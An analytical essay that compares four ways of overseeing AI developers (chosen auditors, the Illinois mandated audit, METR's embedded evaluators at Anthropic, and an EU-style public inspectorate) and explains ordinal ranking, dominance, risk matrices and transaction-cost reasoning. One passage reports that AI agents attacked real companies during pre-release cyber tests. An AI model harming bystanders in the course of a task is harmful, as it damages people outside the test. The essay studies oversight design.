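# Comparing AI oversight arrangements when their costs can only be ranked

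## Four ways to oversee an AI developer, and why their costs are hard to measure

AI oversight means having people who did not build an AI model check the model and its developer. Governments and companies disagree about who should do the checking. A developer can hire an auditor of its own choosing, or a legislature can require it to hire one. Outside researchers can work inside the company. A public body can send its own inspectors. Each of these is an oversight arrangement, which settles who checks an AI developer or system, what access they get, who pays, and what happens after a bad finding.

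An analyst comparing the four arrangements can estimate an auditor's fee, but the cost of a leaked trade secret or a dangerous model that passes inspection is much harder to estimate. Often the analyst knows only that one arrangement runs a greater risk of such a loss than another. Research on other industries has not removed this difficulty. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine high-risk settings, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. It described who audits whom and why, but did not directly measure how well any of the regimes worked.

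### The arrangements in law and practice

The clearest case of a company-chosen auditor (arrangement A in the example that follows) is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four layers of control, which are technical monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. All of it is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company therefore picks its own auditor and settles the terms, and a bad finding goes to the company's own board.

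The accord now has deadlines. White House officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December, and the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments remain voluntary.

Illinois now requires arrangement B, the mandated private audit, by law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require such audits. The requirement applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028,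 each of them must retain an outside auditor every year. The developer selects and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result.

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has written, published and followed a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the task, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the review to take place on its premises. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper (2026) found no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework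 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

At the end of November, the Act was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. Federal law could replace it in practice, because the Act lets developers comply through an equivalent federal rule if the state agency designates one. Several bills in Congress would require independent audits, but none had become law by late 2026, according to Tam's *United States*.

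Embedded evaluators (arrangement C) work inside the developer with continuing access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in an essay of September 2026, and OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the limits. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. METR is in the top tier of three; SecureBio,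 a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A bad finding by METR therefore leads to publication but not to a legal penalty.

A public inspectorate (arrangement D) is a government body that examines models and developers with its own staff. The nearest case is the European Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, the broad models that underlie products such as chatbots. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and request access, including to source code. It can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because it may appoint independent experts to evaluate models, the European system is less purely public than arrangement D. The United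 States has only a weaker version. In June 2026 Trump ordered a regime for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, but Crowell & Moring note that it is voluntary.

Legislators can also combine the types. In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate who may audit AI systems but don't require any developer to have an audit. Governor Gavin Newsom then issued an order that raises the possibility of placing state-credentialed verifiers on site at frontier companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This would combine the embedded evaluator's continuing presence with a public check on the evaluator's credentials.

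### What oversight costs

Besides the financial cost, a comparison of these arrangements has to include delay, leaked secrets, hazards that the overseer misses, the overseer's capture by the company, and the harm that testing can do.

The costs of fees and staff can be stated in money. Stein and colleagues use a salary of $122,000 for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst in the United States. In what they describe as a rough first approximation, they estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US could need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. At that salary, every hundred analysts would cost $12.2 million a year in pay alone, and AI specialists may well cost more. The costs can also fall on unexpected parties. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies have supplied it with model access and tokens (the units in which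 they meter a model's use), according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Donors and developers therefore bear costs that don't appear on any invoice. In Illinois, the state agency will recover its expenses for administering the Act from the large developers, in proportionate shares.

Delay can be measured as the number of days between the end of a developer's own testing and the release of a model, but people who agree on that number may still disagree on whether the delay is a cost. The developer loses revenue on each of those days. In his September essay, however, Amodei urged the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models, and for someone who shares that view, a week's wait could be a gain.

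Nobody knows what a secret is worth to a rival until the rival has it, and the developer, which can estimate this best, has a reason to exaggerate. Oversight arrangements can still be ranked by exposure, which grows with the number of outsiders who see sensitive material and with their freedom to publish. Developers limit exposure through redactions, but these also limit what others can check. In November 2026, after about eleven weeks with internal data and interviews with staff, METR published a report on Anthropic, from work separate from the embedded programme. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing more detailed estimates. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish,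 one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. His defence is reasonable, but readers cannot judge how much checking they gave up or how much secrecy this protected.

Missed hazards are probably the largest cost and certainly the least visible, since a hazard that every inspector overlooked leaves no record until it does damage. One could rank the arrangements on this cost by inspectors' access and staffing, but those two criteria may produce opposite rankings. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected to Anthropic's scheme on the grounds that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess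 AI risks*. He expects a team of that size to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the material it receives. Krell works for a security vendor and offers no data on METR's workload, but his objection has force because permission to read everything is less useful to people who don't have time to read it.

False reassurance makes a missed hazard worse. In CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, fears that the Illinois audit will become "a security blanket". Her members would have to pay for such audits, so her testimony should be treated with caution, but the mechanism is plausible. A customer or legislator who mistakes a certificate of compliance for a certificate of safety may drop other precautions.

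Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the interests of the company it oversees. It has no natural unit, so analysts infer it from circumstances such as who selects and pays the overseer. Stein and colleagues explain that auditors selected by the company they audit have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again. Public bodies, by contrast, answer to public scrutiny. But Stein and colleagues warn that many auditors appointed by public authorities also have conflicts of interest, for instance because they sell consulting services. The arrangements can be roughly ranked by their risk of capture, though the order of those in the middle is open to dispute.

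Finally, a test can hurt people who have no part in it. To learn whether a model can break into computer systems, evaluators let it try, and a badly configured test can let the attempt reach a real target. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that AI agents have attacked real companies during tests before release. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models in July 2026. A halt protects bystanders from the test but leaves the model's abilities unexamined for as long as it lasts. It is not obvious which of the four arrangements is worst for bystanders, and an analyst may have to leave them unranked. Evaluators with deep access can run more dangerous tests, but they are also well placed to notice a faulty one.

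### Prices, orders and proxies

We have different kinds of information about the costs above. In a cardinal measurement, such as money or hours, the sizes of differences are meaningful, so the gap between $10 million and $20 million equals the gap between $20 million and $30 million. An ordinal ranking shows only which option has more of something, not how much more. The finishing order of a race, for example, doesn't show whether the winner won narrowly or easily. Stein and colleagues plot their industries by rank, according to how critical each industry is and how far public bodies take part in its audits, and they warn that "distances between points are not meaningful".

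A criterion is one respect in which an analyst compares the arrangements, such as running cost or independence. When something can't be observed directly, the analyst may use a proxy, an observable quantity that takes its place. Stein and colleagues use salaries as a proxy for the rarity of an auditor's skills, and the number of news search results (43 million for nuclear cybersecurity) as a proxy for how much the public cares about a risk. They then sort each figure into high, medium or low. It is right to discard the extra detail, because a count of news items is precise but only loosely related to public concern.

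*AI's Risky Business* (Budish, 2021) gives reasons not to put a sum of money on every cost and decide by the total. Budish distinguishes two ways of measuring risk: one calculates and models it, and the other describes it qualitatively through discussion among the people it affects. He holds that numbers give a "false certainty" when the technology changes quickly and its effects vary from place to place. He adds that the choice of method also determines which harms, evidence and experts count.

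An invented example shows how the false certainty arises. Suppose a public inspectorate costs $40 million a year more than a company-chosen auditor and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the figure for property damage in the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk, the expected saving is $10 million a year, less than the inspectorate's extra cost. If it would cost $10 billion, the expected saving is $100 million a year, more than the extra cost. Even if the staffing figure is accurate to the dollar, the answer depends on guesses about the size of the disaster and how much the inspectorate lowers its chance.

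*Governing Hyperobjects*, a contribution to a 2025 workshop on law and economics, goes much further than Budish. It argues that AI belongs to a class of things so vast and entangled that the consequences of acting on them are incalculable. Read literally, this would rule out ranking costs as well as pricing them. But the argument is about AI worldwide, and it gives little reason to doubt that an inspectorate with hundreds of staff costs more than one auditor's yearly visit.

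Numbers are useful too, because a minister cannot tell from a ranking alone whether deeper access is worth another $40 million, and governments do publish cost estimates when they propose rules. Budish grants that a qualitative approach brings unpredictability. His two methods also leave out a middle course, which is to keep the prices that exist, rank costs where only a ranking is defensible, and leave a gap where neither is available. Lawmakers sometimes work this way already. Budish recounts that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act allowed the Commission to add a system to the high-risk list if its risk was "equivalent to or greater than" that of systems already covered, a test that requires a comparison but no sum of money.

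### An illustrative ranking of the four arrangements

The rankings in the table are illustrative. They are plausible given the cases above, but nobody has measured them. A is the company-chosen auditor, B the mandated private audit, C embedded evaluators, and D the public inspectorate.

| Criterion (illustrative rankings) | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost (cheapest first) | A | B | C | D |
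| Depth of access (deepest first) | C | D | B | A |
| Independence (most independent first) | D | B | C | A |

The ranks don't measure how much the costs differ. A might be cheaper than B by a few thousand dollars and B cheaper than C by millions, so adding up the ranks as if they were scores would be a mistake.

Running cost means the combined yearly spending of the developer, the overseer and the state. The company-chosen auditor ranks as the cheapest because the developer can keep the job small. A mandated audit ranks second because the law fixes its scope and it needs some public administration. Embedded evaluators rank third because they work all year round, and an inspectorate ranks last because it has to maintain its own workforce. The order of the mandated audit and the embedded evaluators is open to dispute, since six evaluators might cost less than one thorough audit by a large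 firm. The inspectorate's last place is also open to dispute if one inspectorate serves many developers and the comparison is of cost per developer.

Embedded evaluators (C) rank first on depth of access because they see internal systems day after day, much as employees do. An inspectorate (D) can compel disclosure but works from outside. The Illinois auditor (B) sees what a compliance audit requires, and the company-chosen auditor (A) sees what the developer agrees to show. Ranking C above D is doubtful because the Commission can request source code under threat of a fine, while METR has no access to model architecture and is there at Anthropic's invitation. A ranks last because it guarantees the least access, though a generous developer could show its chosen auditor more than Illinois requires.

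The public inspectorate (D) ranks first on independence because the developer neither chooses nor pays it, although a government that wants its own AI industry to win may press inspectors to be lenient. The company-chosen auditor ranks last because the developer selects it, pays it and writes its terms. Placing B above C is the weakest judgement in the table. An Illinois auditor depends on fees from the companies it audits and will usually want to be hired again. METR takes no fees, and Anthropic's evaluators may not hold its shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico. B still ranks higher because the law requires an audit every year, so a developer that dislikes the findings can change its auditor but cannot avoid being audited. Embedded evaluators have no such protection if their invitation lapses. A reader who cares more about financial independence than about this legal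 protection could reasonably rank C above B.

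## What follows from a ranking and what does not

Ranks cannot be added as if they were scores. In the illustrative table, the ranks add up to 7 for the mandated audit, the embedded evaluators and the inspectorate, and to 9 for the company-chosen auditor. These totals do not justify reporting a three-way tie with the company-chosen auditor last.

### Scale types and the invariance test

The usual answer comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) responded to a British committee that had debated for seven years whether anyone can measure sensations such as loudness. Stevens replied that there are several kinds of measurement, and that the kind determines which calculations make sense. He distinguished four types of scale by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they record.

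| Scale | What the numbers record | Changes that preserve it | Example from oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are the same or different | Any exchange of one label for another | An auditor's licence number |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Low, medium or high risk of capture |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | The date on which an audit begins |
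| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios, with a true zero | Multiplying by a positive constant | An audit fee |

A length in inches and the same length in centimetres are equally legitimate, so no conclusion about length should depend on the choice of unit. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates Stevens's rule to use only statistics that stay the same when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another. For ordinal data, every set of numbers that keeps the order is legitimate, so a conclusion is sound only if it holds under all of them. This is the invariance test. "The middle case is rated medium" passes because the middle case stays in the middle whatever numbers the analyst attaches to the categories, but statements about totals and averages often fail.

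Suppose option X scores high on one criterion and low on another, while option Y scores medium on both. An analyst converts these ratings into numbers and adds them up.

| Numbers for low, medium, high | Total for X | Total for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 | X |
| 1, 4, 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Y |

All three sets of numbers keep the order of low, medium and high, but one produces a tie, one a win for X and one a win for Y. X wins whenever the step from medium to high is larger than the step from low to medium. The words contain no information about the size of either step, so the analyst determined the winner by choosing the numbers, probably without meaning to.

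An analyst can find out whether a reversal is possible without trying every set of numbers, by counting how many of each option's scores lie above each boundary between categories. Y has two scores above low and X has one, which favours Y. X has one score above medium and Y has none, which favours X. Because each option is ahead at one boundary, each wins under some relabelling. If one option were ahead at every boundary, it would have the higher total under every relabelling.

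The three-way tie in the illustrative table fails in the same way. Suppose each place earns a set number of points, the same on every criterion. With 6, 5, 3 and 1 points for first to fourth place, the mandated audit wins with 13 points, while the embedded evaluators and the inspectorate get 12 each. With 8, 4, 3 and 1, the embedded evaluators win with 14. If third place then earns 2 points instead of 3, the inspectorate wins with 13.

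The company-chosen auditor loses to the embedded evaluators under every such scheme, because each has one first place and the evaluators' other two places are better. But this result depends on giving first place for low running cost the same value as first place for depth of access. A finance ministry that gave running cost ten times the weight of the other criteria would rank the company-chosen auditor first overall.

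Economists have argued about this problem in research on happiness, where people answer on scales such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, concluded that such answers are unlikely ever to show which of two groups is happier on average without further assumptions about how happiness is distributed. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, checked how much this problem affects published work by reproducing 73 papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimates of effects such as that of unemployment on life satisfaction. If the answers are purely ordinal, then for about 60 per cent of the results, some relabelling of the answers reverses the direction.

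That share falls to about 25 per cent when Kaiser and Lepinteur admit only plausible relabellings. Their experiments on how people use such scales found that most treat the steps as roughly equal, which rules out the more extreme sets of numbers. Knowing a little about the size of the steps therefore protects more than half of the vulnerable results. It helps less with comparisons of size, because the estimated trade-off between income and unemployment still varied a great deal under plausible relabellings. Nobody has run comparable experiments on what officials mean by a "high" risk of capture, so an analyst of AI oversight can't assume that the steps are equal.

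Some statisticians think Stevens was too strict. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that his scheme never dealt with the criticisms made when he proposed it, and that it ignores later developments in data analysis. Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data often "leads to fruitful results", and he didn't want to outlaw it. That is a fair defence of using averages to explore data, but it doesn't help a legislator who is about to choose the inspectorate because it has the highest total, when a one-point change in the scoring would have put the evaluators first.

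### When one arrangement costs more and catches more

Comparisons of two oversight arrangements will probably find, most often, that the more expensive one also catches more hazards. This finding doesn't show which arrangement is better. Suppose an inspectorate costs $1 million a year more than a mandated audit and catches ten more serious hazards a year. Each additional hazard caught costs $100,000, which most people would pay. The finding would be the same if the inspectorate cost $100 million a year more and caught one more serious hazard every ten years, but each additional hazard caught would then cost $1 billion. Paying that much makes sense only if the average hazard would do at least $1 billion in damage.

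If one arrangement costs more and catches more hazards than another, the rankings don't even show which costs less per hazard caught. The more expensive arrangement costs less per hazard if it costs twice as much and catches three times as many, but more if it costs three times as much and catches twice as many.

A ranking of arrangements also does not show whether any of them is worth having, because the top-ranked option may only be the best of several bad ones. An analyst who wants to know whether oversight is worthwhile has to include "no oversight" among the options. Even then, the ranking will usually not settle the question, because having no oversight costs the least and catches the least, and a ranking cannot show whether the lower cost justifies catching less.

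### Dominance

The difficulty disappears when one arrangement costs less and catches more hazards than another. Everyone who wants lower costs and fewer missed hazards will then prefer it, however they weigh the two. This is called dominance, which means that one option is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on at least one. Dominance passes the invariance test because relabelling the scores without changing their order cannot turn a better score into a worse one, and the dominated option ranks lower under any set of positive weights.

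The same reasoning can rank total costs that nobody can add up. Suppose that one arrangement has higher fees than another, causes a longer delay and exposes more secrets. Its total cost is higher at any positive price for a day of delay or a leaked secret. But the list of costs must be complete, since one forgotten component could reverse the order. People must also agree that more of each component is worse. Some may count delay as a gain, and for them the ranking no longer follows.

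Dominance usually produces a partial order, which ranks some pairs of arrangements and leaves others unranked. An unranked pair differs from a tie because saving one dollar on either arrangement would break a tie. If one arrangement is much cheaper and the other gives much deeper access, the pair stays unranked after such a saving. A government that flips a coin between unranked arrangements may therefore be making a serious mistake, though doing so between tied ones is harmless.

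In the illustrative table, no arrangement dominates another, so all six pairs remain unranked. The company-chosen auditor is cheaper than every other arrangement but has the shallowest access and the least independence. The mandated audit is cheaper and more independent than the embedded evaluators but has shallower access. The inspectorate has deeper access and more independence than the mandated audit but costs more. The embedded evaluators are cheaper than the inspectorate and have deeper access but are less independent.

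This result is fragile because some of the illustrative ranks are open to dispute. If the embedded evaluators ranked ahead of the mandated audit on both running cost and independence, they would dominate it. The inspectorate would also dominate the audit if it cost less per developer. An analyst with a limited research budget should check these disputed ranks first, because either change would remove the audit from the list.

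*What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) gives the chance that dominance settles a pair when the criteria are independent and there are no ties. Either option is equally likely to be better on each criterion, so with k criteria, each option has a 1/2ᵏ chance of being better on all of them. The chance that one of them dominates is therefore 2/2ᵏ, or 2¹⁻ᵏ, which is 50 per cent for two criteria, 25 per cent for three and 6.25 per cent for five.

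Long lists of criteria therefore make it hard to eliminate anything. In simulated problems with many possible solutions, Allmendinger and colleagues found that the share of solutions not dominated by any other was under 5 per cent with two criteria, about half with seven, and more than 99 per cent with twenty. An advocate can exploit this by splitting one criterion into several until an option that would have been eliminated has an advantage on one of them. An advocate can also leave out a criterion on which a favourite does badly. Whoever draws up the list should fix it before ranking the options.

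Real criteria are seldom independent. When they are positively correlated, an option that does well on one tends to do well on the others, and dominance becomes more likely. Negative correlation makes it less likely. The size of the effect can be worked out for three criteria if the differences between two options follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and every pair of criteria has the same correlation r. Doubling a formula in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010), to allow for either option winning, gives the chance of dominance:

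1/4 + (3/2π) × arcsin r

This is 25 per cent when r is zero, 50 per cent when r is +0.5, and zero when r is −0.5. When r is −0.5, the three differences, measured on a common scale, always sum to zero, so an option with any advantage must also have a disadvantage.

Oversight is closer to the negative case, because access and independence tend to cost money. In the illustrative table, the order by cheapness is the reverse of the order by depth of access for five of the six pairs, and the same is true of the order by independence. If the table were filled in at random, at least one arrangement would dominate another about 74 per cent of the time (3,624 of the 13,824 ways to order four options on three criteria contain no dominance). No arrangement in the table dominates another, mostly because cost conflicts with quality.

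### A chosen auditor and an assigned one

Dominance is more likely between two versions of the same arrangement, because they share most of their features. In Illinois, the developer chooses its auditor. In a variant, a state agency could assign an auditor from a list of qualified firms, with the scope of the audit, the legal right of access, the frequency and the penalties unchanged. The auditor would no longer need to please the developer to be rehired, so independence should improve. If running cost and depth of access also stayed the same, the variant would dominate the current arrangement.

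The claim that access stays the same is doubtful. The legal right wouldn't change, but an assigned firm might know less about AI than the one the developer would have picked. If the agency assigned a new firm every year, each would have to learn how the company works. More firms would also see sensitive material, which matters if exposure of secrets is one of the criteria. The agency could reduce these problems by admitting only firms with proven expertise and assigning each for several years.

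Independence might not improve either if the agency is under pressure to pick lenient firms. Drawing the auditor by lot would protect against this. Even then, the ranking gives only the direction of the expected change. Measuring its size requires trials, and researchers have run one on auditor assignment.

Running cost is harder to equalise. The agency would have the new expenses of maintaining the list and running the draw, while the developer would save the time and legal fees it now spends finding an auditor. If the new expenses exceed the savings by even a dollar, running cost is worse and strict dominance fails. Dominance is therefore plausible but unproven, and it depends on a small difference between two administrative costs.

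### Risk matrices and bounds on magnitudes

Many organisations compare risks with a risk matrix, a grid with frequency categories along one side and severity categories along the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. In a 2008 critique, the risk analyst Anthony Cox showed that these ratings can put risks in the wrong order.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example of applying an American military standard to two fuel leaks. The first leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the second spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category. The matrix rates the first leak medium, because a single ounce counts as negligible, and the second high. But five ounces an hour add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times what the higher-rated leak spills.

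The analyst could have treated the small leak as a weekly loss of 52.5 pounds, which would have earned a higher rating. But the matrix has no rule for grouping events, and a rating that depends on the grouping isn't a reliable guide to the risk. The same difficulty arises when comparing an overseer who leaks a little commercial information every day with one who might leak a whole model once in ten years.

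The errors are worst when frequent events tend to be mild and rare events severe. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's theoretical case, in which frequency and severity add up to a constant. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, "high" begins at 0.5, and the constant is 0.75. A hazard with frequency 0.7 and severity 0.05 is high on one scale and low on the other, so the matrix rates it medium. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales is rated low. If risk is frequency times severity, the medium hazard has a risk of 0.035 and the low hazard a risk of about 0.14. In this example, every hazard rated medium is less risky than every hazard rated low, so choosing by coin toss would do better than following the matrix.

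Cox also set a minimum requirement for a usable risk matrix, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom category. No top-rated cell can therefore share an edge with a bottom-rated one, so the matrix needs at least three ratings. A matrix that meets this requirement can separate the largest risks from the smallest, but its middle ratings are still unreliable.

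Other researchers have replied that coarse categories can do more than this if their magnitudes are known. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can carry, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Most of their frequency categories spanned a factor of ten, such as 0.001 to 0.0099. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated, the condition Cox warned about, yet the matrix never rated an infection above one with a higher calculated risk. Such errors appeared only after the researchers added hypothetical hazards from a fitted curve. The ratings were still very coarse, and the lowest covered risks that differed by a factor of a thousand. The researchers concluded that organisations should keep using risk matrices to aid discussion but not to make the decision.

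Taggart and Wilke (2025) instead base the ratings for public warnings on probabilistic forecasts of how severe a hazard will be. Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the University of Cambridge, describes a grid whose cells grow with the size of the risk, a shape that the UK used in its 2020 National Risk Register. Members of the public who used such a grid to compare risks answered 11 of 18 questions correctly. That is a modest result, since guessing would yield about 9 if each question offered two options. Krisper would drop matrices and estimate ranges and probabilities instead. This is better where data exist, but it is hard to do for the leak of a trade secret.

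Knowing the numerical limits of the categories can make it possible to rank a pair that their order alone leaves unranked. Vatanpour and colleagues scored low severity as 100 and medium severity as 1,000. If one hazard has medium severity and low frequency, and another has low severity and high frequency, neither dominates, because the first is more severe and the second more frequent. But low frequency means at most 0.00099, so the first hazard's risk is at most 0.99. High frequency means at least 0.01, so the second hazard's risk is at least 1. The second is therefore the greater risk wherever the two lie within their categories. If the first hazard had medium frequency instead, both risks could lie anywhere between 1 and 9.9, and the pair would remain unranked. The severity scores are judgements, however, and a different score for medium severity could leave the original pair unranked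 too.

In the earlier example, a single bound is enough to decide between options X and Y. If the analyst knows that the step from medium to high is larger than the step from low to medium, X wins under every relabelling consistent with that bound.

An upper bound on the agency's cost can also restore the dominance of the assigned auditor over the chosen one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends $60,000 on finding and contracting its auditor, that assignment would remove this expense, and that an official can show the agency would spend no more than $50,000 per audit on the list and the draw. If the audit fee doesn't change, the assigned auditor costs at least $10,000 less in total. With equal access and greater independence, it dominates the chosen auditor, even though the agency's exact cost and the value of independence are unknown. If the official could show only that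 the agency would spend no more than $80,000, either auditor might cost less in total, so the official couldn't tell whether the assigned auditor dominates.

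## Comparing feasible arrangements with each other instead of an ideal

Economists who study institutions compare only arrangements that someone could really set up. They argue that listing an arrangement's faults is not enough to reject it, because every overseer has costs and misses some problems, including whichever one would replace it. Comparing feasible arrangements may also take less information, since the choice depends on the difference between the two arrangements' total costs, which an analyst can sometimes judge without measuring either total.

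### The argument from Coase to Williamson

The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1937 that a company can make a component itself or buy it from another company, and that economists could not explain which it would choose. His explanation was transaction cost, the cost of making, monitoring, adapting and enforcing an agreement, as distinct from the cost of producing the good. Oliver Williamson later turned the idea into a field of research, and his book *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) compares transaction costs to friction in a machine, with misunderstandings, delays and breakdowns in place of grinding gears. In AI oversight, the hours an auditor spends reading documents are a production cost. Transaction costs include arguing over which documents the auditor may see, rewriting the contract when the developer changes its systems, and enforcing a finding.

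Coase added in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and its neighbours would reach an efficient agreement whoever held the legal rights at the start. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) explains that Coase meant this as a reason to study the real costs of bargaining. The people a dangerous AI model might harm can't all negotiate with its developer, which is one reason to have an overseer, though the overseer has transaction costs too.

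According to *Transaction Cost Economics* (Tadelis and Williamson, 2012), Coase complained in 1964 that economists attributed friction to private markets but treated regulation as frictionless. In 1969, Harold Demsetz called this mistake the "nirvana approach", which compares an imperfect existing institution with an ideal one, although the real choice is between imperfect institutions.

Supporters of public and private oversight can both make the mistake of comparing a real arrangement with an ideal one. Those who want public inspectors because private auditors are lenient may be assuming that inspectors never are, and those who prefer private auditors because governments are slow may be assuming that the market works smoothly. California's reformers seem to have made the second assumption when they restructured the state's electricity supply. Williamson (2005), in *Why Law, Economics, and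 Organization?*, cites the economist Paul Joskow's judgement that they relied too much on markets working smoothly and paid too little attention to the hazards of investment and contracting.

Herbert Simon contributed a point about method in 1978, when he argued that it takes only crude evidence to show that one quantity is larger than another, and much finer evidence to find where two quantities balance. Williamson combined these ideas into an argument with four premises:

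1. Arrangements differ in kind, so the choice is between a few distinct packages.
2. Only the difference between their costs matters for the choice.
3. An analyst can know which arrangement costs more without knowing how much more.
4. Features of the task determine which arrangement costs more.

If all four premises are true, an analyst can work out which arrangement costs less by studying the task, without measuring either cost. This would be very useful for AI oversight, but each premise needs qualifying.

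### The premises applied to oversight

Williamson distinguishes arrangements by how strongly they reward people for saving money, how much administrative control they involve, and how they settle disputes. An independent supplier keeps what it saves and can take a dispute to court. A division of a company has weaker incentives and more supervision, and managers settle its disputes with other divisions because courts refuse to hear them. These features occur in particular combinations because others don't work. Tadelis and Williamson call strong incentives under strong central control a "recipe for conflict", since people who are paid from their own profits will resist orders that reduce those profits.

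Oversight arrangements differ in similar ways. An audit firm on a fixed fee profits from finishing early, but an inspector on a salary doesn't. A government can send its inspectors to look at a new hazard the same day, but it may have to renegotiate an auditor's contract before the auditor can look at it.

Audit frequency is a matter of degree. A firm can audit a developer every year, month or week, and one that comes weekly and keeps a desk there is much like an embedded evaluator. An analyst who compares only an annual audit with an inspectorate may pick the inspectorate when a quarterly audit would have been better than both. Comparing the best version of each arrangement avoids this mistake. Williamson accepts that differences in kind and in degree can both matter but expects differences in kind to have larger effects, though nobody has shown that this holds for AI oversight.

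Only the difference in cost between arrangements matters when some form of oversight is certain to go ahead. Williamson warns in his Nobel lecture that even a large transaction cost affects the choice only if it is larger under one arrangement than under another. Suppose that any overseer needs a secure room and help from the developer's engineers, which together cost $3 million a year. An audit costs another $2 million a year and an inspectorate another $6 million. The audit is $4 million a year cheaper, whatever the room and the engineers cost.

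The shared $3 million does not cancel out if "no oversight" is also an option. If oversight prevents $4 million of harm a year, the audit isn't worth having, because its full cost is $5 million. An analyst who dropped the shared cost at the start would compare only $2 million with the $4 million of harm prevented, and would wrongly recommend the audit. Shared costs also matter to a government with a fixed budget, which may be unable to afford either arrangement.

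The premise also assumes that the arrangements are equally effective. A company gets much the same bolts whether it makes them or buys them, but two overseers may find very different numbers of hazards.

Simon's point about crude evidence is most useful when the cost gap is wide or every component of cost is lower under the same arrangement. In Williamson's theory, an arrangement that lowers one component usually raises another. Bringing work inside an organisation makes adapting to surprises easier but weakens incentives and adds bureaucracy. Similarly, an inspectorate doesn't have to renegotiate a contract whenever a model changes, but it has to pay permanent staff. An analyst may know that the first effect lowers costs and the second raises them without knowing which is larger.

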